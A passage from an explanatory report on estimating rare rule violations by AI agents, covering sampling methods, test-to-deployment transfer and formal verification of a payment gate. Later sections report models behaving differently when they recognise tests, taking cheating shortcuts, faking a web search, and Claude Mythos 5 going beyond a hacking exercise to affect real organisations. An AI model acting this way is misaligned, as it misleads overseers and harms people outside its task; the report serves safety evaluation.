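Iterative unalignment, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, does not need such examples. It makes a copy of the model and trains small changes to the copy's parameters. Training rewards the copy for increasing a search signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, and penalises it for departing from the original model at each token. The program strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the tester freezes the copy, draws new outputs from it, and gives each output its exact importance weight.

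They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. The 319 test events had probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most were the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, because the true probability of such an event can be worked out from the model's own next-token probabilities. The table shows how many outputs each method needed to get within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of tests, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million:

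| Model and length of output | Iterative unalignment | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

These figures exclude training, which used 38,400 outputs for each event. With training included, the method was still about 950 times more efficient than plain sampling for the 50-token outputs. With only 128 outputs after training, 95% of its estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were within a factor of about 15.

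The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three given words all had to appear, in any order, the method reduced computation by a factor of at most 11 compared with plain sampling. For the most common of these events, which had a probability of 0.66%, the method needed about 146 times more computation than plain sampling because of the training.

The search signal was also unusually good, since the model's probability for a token is an obvious guide to whether that token will appear. Nobody has an equally good signal for an unapproved payment. Yang and colleagues had agents in mind, and suggest that a signal for one necessary step in a complicated failure, such as issuing a delete command, could be used in place of a signal for the whole failure. But their experiments used single outputs from fixed prompts, without tools or a responsive environment.

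### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the agent and the test distribution unchanged. It divides the path to a violation into levels and spends more runs on the paths that get furthest. If every violating run must pass level 1 and then level 2, then

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(violation | level 2)

Suppose the payment agent breaks the rule only after waiting four hours for an answer and then drafting a payment without approval. Level 1 is the fourth hour of waiting, level 2 is the draft, and the last step is sending it. The company tests each step 1,000 times:

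| Starting point | Attempts | Reach the next level | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 1,000 | 20 wait four hours | 2% |
| 20 saved points after four hours, 50 attempts from each | 1,000 | 50 draft a payment | 5% |
| 50 saved points with a draft, 20 attempts from each | 1,000 | 40 send it | 4% |

The estimate is 2% × 5% × 4% = 0.004%. Plain sampling would take 25,000 runs on average to produce one such violation. If all the saved points at each level are equally dangerous, the typical error of the estimate is about 30% of p, and plain sampling would take about 270,000 runs to match that accuracy.

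The saved points may not be equally dangerous. All later attempts descend from the 20 runs that waited four hours. If one supplier in 200 accounts for most of the danger, those 20 runs will probably not include it, and then none of the 2,000 further attempts will include it either. The estimate will then be too low, for much the same reason as with a poor proposal.

Levels help only with violations that build up gradually. If the agent sometimes pays immediately, without first waiting or drafting anything, that violation is as rare in the first 1,000 attempts as in plain sampling. The method also requires being able to restart the agent from partway through an attempt.

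### Splitting with language models

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that does not require strict levels. The program starts many outputs at once, with equal weights that add up to 1. At regular intervals, it sorts the unfinished outputs into groups and gives each group about the same number of places. If two of 100 outputs fall into a promising group that receives 25 places, the program makes 25 copies from those two and divides their combined weight of 2% equally, so each copy has 0.08%. In crowded groups, it removes some outputs and gives the remaining ones more weight. The final estimate is the total weight of the outputs that show the event.

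The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, but poor groups make it vary more from run to run. Liu and colleagues got their best results by grouping early text by the model's internal activations and later text by a harmfulness score.

TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, produced a toxic story from one test prompt about once in 80,000 attempts. Each estimate of this probability used 14,336 outputs. With that many, plain sampling would find no toxic story in 84% of tests, while the best version of the new method returned zero in about 3%. Its average estimate was within about 4% of the reference value, but that value came from about a million plain samples with only 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be off by 28%. The spread of single estimates was also larger than the probability they were measuring. By the usual measure of precision,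 the method needed about half as many outputs as plain sampling.

They also tested harmful requests on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For one type of request, Llama gave a harmful answer 0.25% of the time, and estimates from 1,024 answers varied less than half as much as they would with plain sampling. For another type, where the rate of harmful answers was 2.6%, the estimates were no less variable than with plain sampling. This fits the general pattern that these methods help only when the event is rare.

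Weighted ensemble sampling also helps when the rule changes. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the old outputs. Two proposal-based methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because their outputs had concentrated on the original event. The best versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed within about 2%. If the payment company decides that split payments also count as violations, it could re-score its old weighted runs in the same way. All the experiments used single responses to fixed prompts, though.

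Splitting can also search over inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a given token the model's most likely next one. Its method searches through the model's internal activations instead of through texts. It measures how close an activation is to producing the target token by the gap between that token's score and the highest score of any other token, and raises the required level step by step until the target token scores highest.

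The tests of the new method covered models with one, two and four layers, and 256 tokens in each of eight input distributions. The tokens' probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Older methods that searched for input texts often found none and estimated the probability as zero. The new method avoided most of these failures, but its errors varied widely in size from token to token. It also depends on a fitted description of how activations normally vary, and an activation it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type. Each event involved only one token, so the experiments do not directly measure failures over many steps.

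The paper's other contribution is a way of scoring estimates when underestimates are the greater danger. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

∫ (from p to p̂) (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the balance between penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss for the low estimate is almost five times that for the high one. With α = 1.5, the new method did better than an older activation-based method on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

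Splitting is easier when a violation can be measured by degree. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The length of an answer shows how close it came to a violation, so the program needs only the answer. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The program made the prompts by turning random numbers into tokens with the help of a second model. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

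### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the risk of each query in a small test and use the results to forecast the risk of the worst query in a much larger deployment. They call the probability that a query produces a violation its elicitation probability. A query that has never produced a violation may still have a small elicitation probability.

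They convert each elicitation probability pᵢ into a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ), which rises with pᵢ. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = aψ + b

Extending this line gives the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, and therefore the highest elicitation probability to expect among 100,000 queries.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 invoices in this way. One in 100 has a violation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a violation probability of at least 0.1%. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

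| Number of invoices | Highest violation probability to expect on one invoice |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The same forecast can give the chance of at least one violation across the whole deployment, by combining the probabilities of all the queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value; the figure across all their settings for this type of forecast was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving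 answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of about five percentage points. None of these tests involved an agent carrying out a task over many steps.

Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, and a tester can read that probability directly from the model. To measure an agent's violation probability, the company would have to run the agent on each invoice many times. A hundred runs on each of 1,000 invoices would cost at least $500,000 at Bhardwaj's prices, and could not distinguish a violation probability of 0.01% on a given invoice from zero.

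The forecast also assumes a particular shape for the tail of the distribution, which contains the most dangerous queries. Extreme-value theory shows that the largest values from many kinds of distribution approximately follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is straight. Their data often fit it, but ten points from a small test cannot establish that the line stays straight far beyond them. If one invoice in 50,000 contains a false approval notice that fools the agent half the time, a test of 1,000 invoices will probably include no such invoice, and the forecast will not account for them. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

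### What each method can certify

An unbiased estimate of the violation probability p is more useful for showing that an agent is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. If the estimate is never negative, it can exceed 20p at most 5% of the time, by the same reasoning that limits the tester's winnings in the betting game. The company can therefore be 95% confident that p is at least one-twentieth of the estimate. An upper limit is harder to obtain, because the sample may miss a violation with a very large weight.

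| Method | What it can certify | What it can only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search | That violations are possible, if it finds one | Nothing about p |
| Plain sampling | An upper limit on p | – |
| Importance sampling | A lower limit on p, and an upper limit if the calculation allows for the largest possible weight | p, if the proposal covers every important kind of violation |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | A lower limit on p | p, if the groups separate dangerous outputs from harmless ones |
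| Splitting through activations | Nothing, because the activations may match no real input | p, if the fitted description of the activations is accurate |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Nothing | The highest risk in a larger set of queries, if the tail has the assumed shape |

When the company chooses the conditions itself, it can get an upper limit on p by testing each type of invoice separately. Suppose it corrects the agent's response to pressing suppliers and then completes 299 clean runs with such suppliers. It can be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule in at most 1% of runs with pressing suppliers. These make up 0.1% of all runs, so they add at most 0.001% to p. But showing that the other invoices also add at most 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean runs, almost as many as if the company had never separated the two types.

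## Do test results carry over to deployment?

A test result carries over only if the deployed runs come from the same distribution as the test runs and the agent behaves the same way in both. Even then, a small chance of violation per run can become a large chance of at least one violation over many runs. A test with no violations can be much weaker evidence than it appears if the runs are dependent, people change how they use the agent, or the agent can recognise a test.

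### How small risks add up

If each run independently has probability p of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, a million runs have a 63% chance of at least one violation. The chance of exactly one is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

A company that wants to avoid any violation must therefore base its threshold on the whole deployment. It might expect 2,395 payments, as many as Coupa's agent prepared in five weeks, and accept a 5% chance that at least one goes out without approval. The violation probability per payment must then be at most about one in 47,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 140,000 test runs without a violation, which would cost at least $700,000 at Bhardwaj's prices.

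For any large N, the company needs about 58 clean test runs for every deployed run. If it accepted an even chance of a violation, it would still need 4.3 clean runs per deployed run.

### Tasks that take several steps

Some harms require the agent to get several steps wrong. Suppose a fraudster wants the payment agent to pay a fake supplier. The agent must add the supplier to its records, accept a false invoice, draft the payment and send it without approval. If the fraudster has to start again after every failed attempt, success is unlikely. But if the fake supplier stays in the records after a later step fails, the fraudster only has to get past each step once.

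In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a clean record proves in each case. They divide a dangerous task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. A tester prepares the situation just before each milestone, lets the agent try it several times, and records whether it ever succeeds. The record is clean if the agent fails every time.

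Their example uses data from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed ten attempts at each of four milestones. Both models are long out of date, so the example illustrates the calculation rather than the abilities of current agents. At 97.5% confidence, the 40 failures support a completion risk of at most 1% for the following numbers of attempts, where one attempt is one try at one milestone:

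| What a failed attempt erases | Attempts with a completion risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| Progress since a checkpoint after the second milestone | 20 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The figure of 20 follows from their general formula, and the others are their own results.

The figure of 169 takes only a few steps to derive. If every failure erases all progress, the agent can complete the task only by passing all four milestones in a row. With B attempts, such a streak can end at attempt 4, attempt 5 and so on up to attempt B, which makes B − 3 possible places. The chance of a streak at any one of them is at most the product of the four success probabilities. The chance of at least one streak is at most the sum over all the places:

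P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄

The 40 failures limit this product. At 97.5% confidence, the tester can rule out any four probabilities that would make the record less than 2.5% likely. The remaining ones satisfy

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10 ≥ 0.025

Within this limit, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four probabilities are equal. Each is then 8.81%, and their product is 0.00602%. Dividing 1% by this product gives just over 166, so B − 3 is at most 166 and B is at most 169. The sum slightly overstates the risk, because an agent that passes one milestone and fails the next uses two attempts on one failed streak. The computer-assisted proof uses the exact risk and reaches B = 185.

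If a failure does not erase earlier successes, the agent needs only four successes in total. With an 8.81% chance of success per attempt, its chance of completing the task is 0.82% in ten attempts, 1.2% in 11 and 99.99% in 169. The same 40 failures therefore limit the risk to 1% if a failure erases earlier successes, but are compatible with near-certain completion if it does not.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. For a four-milestone task, when the risk is small, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk if each failure erases all progress, but multiplies it by about 16 if failures erase none. To limit the risk to 0.01% over a million attempts, a tester would need about 1,200 recorded failures in the first case and 16 million in the second.

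All these figures assume that the agent can't skip a milestone and that its chance of passing one is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this assumption. They also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. A prepared situation may lack something useful that the agent would have found on the way there. Multilevel splitting avoids this problem because it continues from situations that the agent reached by itself.

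### Hidden causes

An agent can have a low average chance of passing each milestone and still pass all of them more often than the product of those chances. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones and one hidden cause. With probability r, the cause is present and the agent passes every milestone it tries. Otherwise it passes none. A tester who tries each milestone in fresh sessions finds a success rate of r for each and might multiply them to get r², but the agent passes both with probability r.

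For the fraudster's target, the hidden cause might be that the payment agent sometimes fails to load its safety instructions at the start of a session. If this happens in 5% of sessions, the agent makes both mistakes in 5% of sessions, not the 0.25% found by multiplying the two rates. The gap is larger for the four-milestone record. Forty failures in separate sessions are compatible with a hidden cause that is present 8.8% of the time. The chance of completing the task in four attempts could then be 8.8%, about 1,460 times the 0.006% that multiplication gives.

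Hidden causes can affect whole runs as well as steps. Suppose that on 2% of days the connection to the approval system fails, and on those days the payment agent pays every invoice without asking. On other days it never breaks the rule. Over a long period, it breaks the rule in 2% of runs. If runs were independent, 299 of them at that rate would all be free of violations only 0.2% of the time. But if the company does all its test runs on one day, the agent has a 98% chance of passing.

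The violations would also be spread differently over time. At 100 payments a day, independent violations with p = 2% would occur on 87% of days, usually one to four a day. With the faulty connection, one day in 50 has 100 violations and the rest have none. Both cases average two violations a day in the long run, but the company may be able to recover two payments and not 100.

Spreading the test runs over many days and servers makes the tester more likely to find such a cause, but it won't reveal one that exists only in deployment.

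### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Benchmarks often run an agent many times on a small set of tasks. Those runs share a cause too, because a task that is dangerous once is likely to be dangerous again. If a test has K tasks with m runs each, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts of two runs on the same task, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the violation probability equally precisely:

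Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 tasks, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 300/5.5, or about 55.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 19 |

No matter how often the company repeats the 30 tasks, it learns no more than it would from 60 independent runs. If the agent breaks the rule on every foreign-currency invoice and no others, the correlation between runs on the same invoice is 1, so repeating an invoice adds no information. If the agent is equally likely to break the rule on any invoice, the correlation is zero and repeats are as informative as new tasks.

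The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a test with no violations proves. For a direct calculation, suppose the violation probability varies between tasks according to a Beta distribution with an average of 1%, and that the correlation between runs on the same task is 0.5. The agent would then complete ten runs on each of 30 tasks without a violation 41% of the time, compared with 4.9% for 300 independent runs. A company that ignored the correlation would use the second figure and wrongly report 95% confidence that the average violation probability is below 1%.

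Testers can avoid the problem by drawing more tasks and running each one once. Repeating a task still helps them find out whether a violation comes from the invoice or from chance.

### Can a language-model agent's runs be independent at all?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that standard sampling bounds do not directly apply to language-model agents. Among their reasons are that identical instructions can lead to different plans, and that each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, whereas the standard bounds assume independent observations.

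The first reason is mistaken because random variation between results is different from change over time. The bounds require the probability of a violation to stay the same, but the results can vary. Coin tosses are the textbook example of independent observations, even though tossing a coin the same way twice can give different results.

The second reason is true of steps but not necessarily of runs. The payment agent's steps are strongly dependent, since its risk jumps after three hours of waiting. But if the company starts each test run with an empty memory, a restored environment and a freshly drawn invoice, nothing in one run affects the next. Each run then violates the rule with the same probability p, and the clean-record bound holds exactly. The tester doesn't need to know how the steps within a run depend on each other, because the monitor gives one verdict per run.

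The objection does apply when testers count steps. Ten runs of 30 steps are ten observations of the payment rule, not 300. It also applies when something carries over between runs:

- The agent keeps notes about which managers answer quickly, and relies on them later.
- The test bank account isn't reset, so earlier payments change what the agent sees.
- The provider updates the language model halfway through the test.

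If the deployed agent keeps notes and the test copies start without any, the test measures only the agent's first run. The company could define a run as a whole month of work and test many simulated months, which is valid but expensive. E-processes can also handle dependence between runs, but they give a weaker conclusion.

Bensalem and colleagues instead want separate guarantees for three layers of protection, which check the agent's plan, the situation it is acting in and its physical movements. They want to combine these into one guarantee for the system, which is harder because the uncertainty grows with each layer and layers that share a language model can fail together. A test of whole runs avoids both difficulties, because joint failures already count towards p. But it doesn't show which layer failed, and the company has to repeat the whole test whenever it changes a layer.

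### When deployment differs from the test

Independent runs support claims only about the distribution they were drawn from. Suppose the payment agent breaks the rule on 0.05% of domestic invoices and 6% of foreign-currency ones. If 1% of the test invoices are in a foreign currency, the overall violation rate p is 0.11%, and the agent has a 72% chance of passing the 299-run test. If the company then expands abroad and the foreign-currency share rises to 20%, p rises to 1.24%, and the same agent no longer meets the 1% requirement.

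The company could reweight its old results to match the new mix, counting each foreign-currency run 20 times and each domestic run about 0.8 times. But reweighting adds no new runs, and the 299 test runs include only about three foreign-currency invoices. Three clean runs support an upper bound of 63% on the violation rate for such invoices, so those invoices alone could raise p to about 13%.

Stratified sampling, which tests each type of invoice separately, works better. If the agent completes 299 clean runs on each type, the company can be 95% confident that p is at most 1% for any mix of the two. The company doesn't have to correct for testing twice because the agent must pass both tests, just as when it must pass a test for each of several rules. The agent in this example would almost certainly fail the test on foreign-currency invoices.

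Neither method covers a situation that the company didn't think of. If 3% of deployed runs use a tool that was absent from the test, p could be as high as 4%, even if the agent breaks the rule in only 1% of the other runs. The company must test the tool or keep the agent from using it.

Users also adapt. A simulated supplier who follows a script sends the same messages whatever the agent replies, while a real one can try something else after a refusal. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, calculate how a safety guarantee weakens over a long conversation. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe at each turn, whatever came before, the guarantee for the whole conversation falls to 60% after ten turns and 8% after 50. They derive better limits for conversations with a suitable structure,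 but their formal guarantee covers only small changes to a message, such as a few altered characters, and not an attacker who gradually changes the subject. They cite one such attack, Crescendo, that succeeded almost every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns.

### Sampling from real use

The most direct way to match the deployment distribution is to draw tests from it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations users had with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

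The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. It could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were correct in seven. Its forecasts of the rates were usually within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, because many of the rates barely changed.

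One forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. If the threshold had been 10 per 100,000, a company relying on the forecast would have released a model that misbehaved at more than three times the permitted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A confidence interval would not have accounted for them, because it covers only the random error from sampling conversations.

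Realistic simulation is harder for agents because their tools act on the world. A company can't let an untested payment agent make real bank transactions, for example. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks, and gave it the original run, a matching copy of the code, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to some services. A second model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without these resources for the imitating model, the figure was 11.6%.

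Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations, but they can use public ones. On a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the same method was off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 on recent private data. The collection contains chats rather than agents' runs, so it can't replace a company's own invoices.

Sampling from real use is likely to miss very rare violations. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones. They suggest sampling dangerous conditions more often and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on a model's new abilities.

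Test results also go out of date. Bensalem and colleagues point out that when a provider updates or replaces the language model, the tester has to estimate violation rates again from fresh runs. Rates can also change while the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during one model's time in use than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of it. A company should therefore retest at regular intervals as well as after every change, and can use e-processes to monitor the agent between tests.

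### Agents that recognise tests

Even a test with the right mix of tasks can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. In a trial reported in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

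The 96% doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. But the figure does limit what we can conclude from a clean record. Suppose the payment agent suspected a test in 96% of its 299 clean runs. That leaves only about 12 runs without suspicion, which support a violation rate of at most 22%. If suspicion makes no difference, all 299 runs count, but we can't tell from the clean record alone whether that is the case.

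Anthropic examined its audits of Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal state. In 43% of the audits, a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

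Test recognition matters most when models often identify tests as tests but rarely mistake real use for a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read finished runs and classify each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations simulated from real use. This measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, but it may not do so unprompted.

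### What happens when the signs of a test change

Several studies have changed the signs that a model is being tested, or the model's awareness of those signs, and measured the effect. Some found that models behave worse when less aware of being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that removed reasoning about evaluation from a model's thoughts. The model then acted covertly more often. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models' internal activations to weaken their awareness of being tested. The effects went in different directions, but Qwen3 became more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

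The reverse experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), showed the clearest difference between models. It used a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating, and in some runs added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds, a test labelled as a benchmark would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five but barely change the result for Fable 5.1.

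OpenAI found the opposite pattern in six models, which all behaved worse in safety tests than in similar real situations (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). In a test of whether coding agents respect warnings, the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

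Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it recognises the test. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for an attack. They then tested this explanation directly. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. This experiment supports their explanation better than the comparison with real use does, because the test situations in that comparison only approximately matched the real ones.

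Other results are also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that outright refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.8 percentage points when the request was framed as hypothetical. That would make a model look more dangerous in a test than in real use. A model's ability to detect a test also poorly predicted whether its behaviour changed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because an obviously staged hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one run, the model poured a liquid after concluding that a test probably required it to.

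The payment company can't use these studies to correct its own results, because the effect varies in size and direction between models and most of the measured rates are far above 1%. The company could run its own comparison, using the same invoices with and without signs of a test. But it would need about 4,700 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in p from 0.5% to 1%.

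### Mistaking real use for a test

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026 the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

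They conclude that testers should treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. When counting violations, the company should therefore keep runs in which the agent thought the payment was fake, because the agent could also think this when dealing with a real bank.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better in the same exercise, and that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

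More realistic tests reduce the problem, but models are also getting better at noticing flaws in them. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations. Anthropic likewise thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The payment company can avoid some of this by testing on real invoices while a separate system holds every payment above $1,000 until a person has checked it. The agent then works in its real environment, and the company loses no money if the agent attempts a violation. However, the agent may still recognise the test if it notices that a payment never arrives.

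## How does statistical testing compare with formal verification?

Formal verification proves that every behaviour of a program, or of a model of a system, satisfies a specification. Statistical testing only estimates an upper bound on how often violations occur, but it tests the agent the company actually runs. The payment company needs both. It can prove that its payment software refuses unapproved payments whatever the language model does. It has no proof that the agent never misleads the manager who approves payments, so it has to test for that.

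### What a proof covers

A proof starts from an exact description of a system and shows that no behaviour the description allows can break the rule. This includes behaviours too unlikely to show up in any practical test. Since the proof doesn't depend on a sample, it has no false assurance rate. If the description is right, the violation probability is zero.

The proof's usefulness therefore depends on how accurate the description is. For a small program, the description can be the program's own code, and the main remaining risk is a fault in the compiler or the computer. A description of an office has to simplify its managers, suppliers and deadlines, so a proof based on it may not hold in the real office.

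The two main ways to produce a proof are model checking and theorem proving. Model checking follows every possible move from the starting state and looks for a state that breaks the rule. Model checkers that solve Markov chains also need the probability of each move, but proving that something never happens requires only the possible moves. Theorem proving builds a logical argument step by step, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Theorem proving can handle systems with an unlimited number of states, such as a tool that accepts payments of any amount.

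Neither method works on the internal calculations of a large language model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, points out that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify the problem, but the conclusions would not apply to the real model. The company can still prove some properties of the software around the model.

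### Model checking the payment gate

Suppose the agent can pay only by calling a payment tool, and a small program called the gate decides whether to send each payment to the bank. When a manager approves a payment, the approval system issues a token, which is a signed record of the invoice, recipient and exact amount. The gate refuses any payment over $1,000 unless it comes with a matching, unused token.

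The first version of the gate checks the token when the agent calls the tool, and marks it as used when the payment goes out. For a single $5,000 payment, the model needs only the state of the token, the number of calls that the gate has cleared but not yet acted on, and the number of payments sent. It allows the agent to call the tool at any time and for any reason, so the result holds for any language model, even a hostile one. The model checker finds this path:

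| Step | What happens | Token | Calls cleared | Payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Manager approves the payment | valid | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Agent calls the tool | valid | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Agent calls the tool again | valid | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Gate sends a payment and marks the token as used | used | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Gate sends the other payment | used | 0 | 2 |

The company has paid $10,000 on one approval for $5,000 because the gate cleared the second call before marking the token as used. If the agent makes two such calls in quick succession in one run in 10,000, sampling has a 97% chance of missing this error in 299 runs. The model checker finds the sequence of steps that causes it, however unlikely that sequence is.

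To fix the error, the company makes the gate check the token and mark it as used in one indivisible step. The system can now reach only four states:

| State | If the manager approves | If the agent calls the tool | If the gate is ready to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | valid token | refused | – |
| Valid token | – | payment cleared, token used | – |
| Payment cleared | – | refused | payment sent |
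| Payment sent | – | refused | – |

A refused call leaves the state unchanged, so the four states cover runs of any length. No path leads to a second payment, which completes the proof. If a manager approves the same payment again, the approval system issues a new token, and the same table applies to the new token.

The proof is this short because it describes the gate, not the agent's plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, but that exhaustive model checking still can't handle long programming tasks, which can take hundreds of actions.

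### What the proof leaves out

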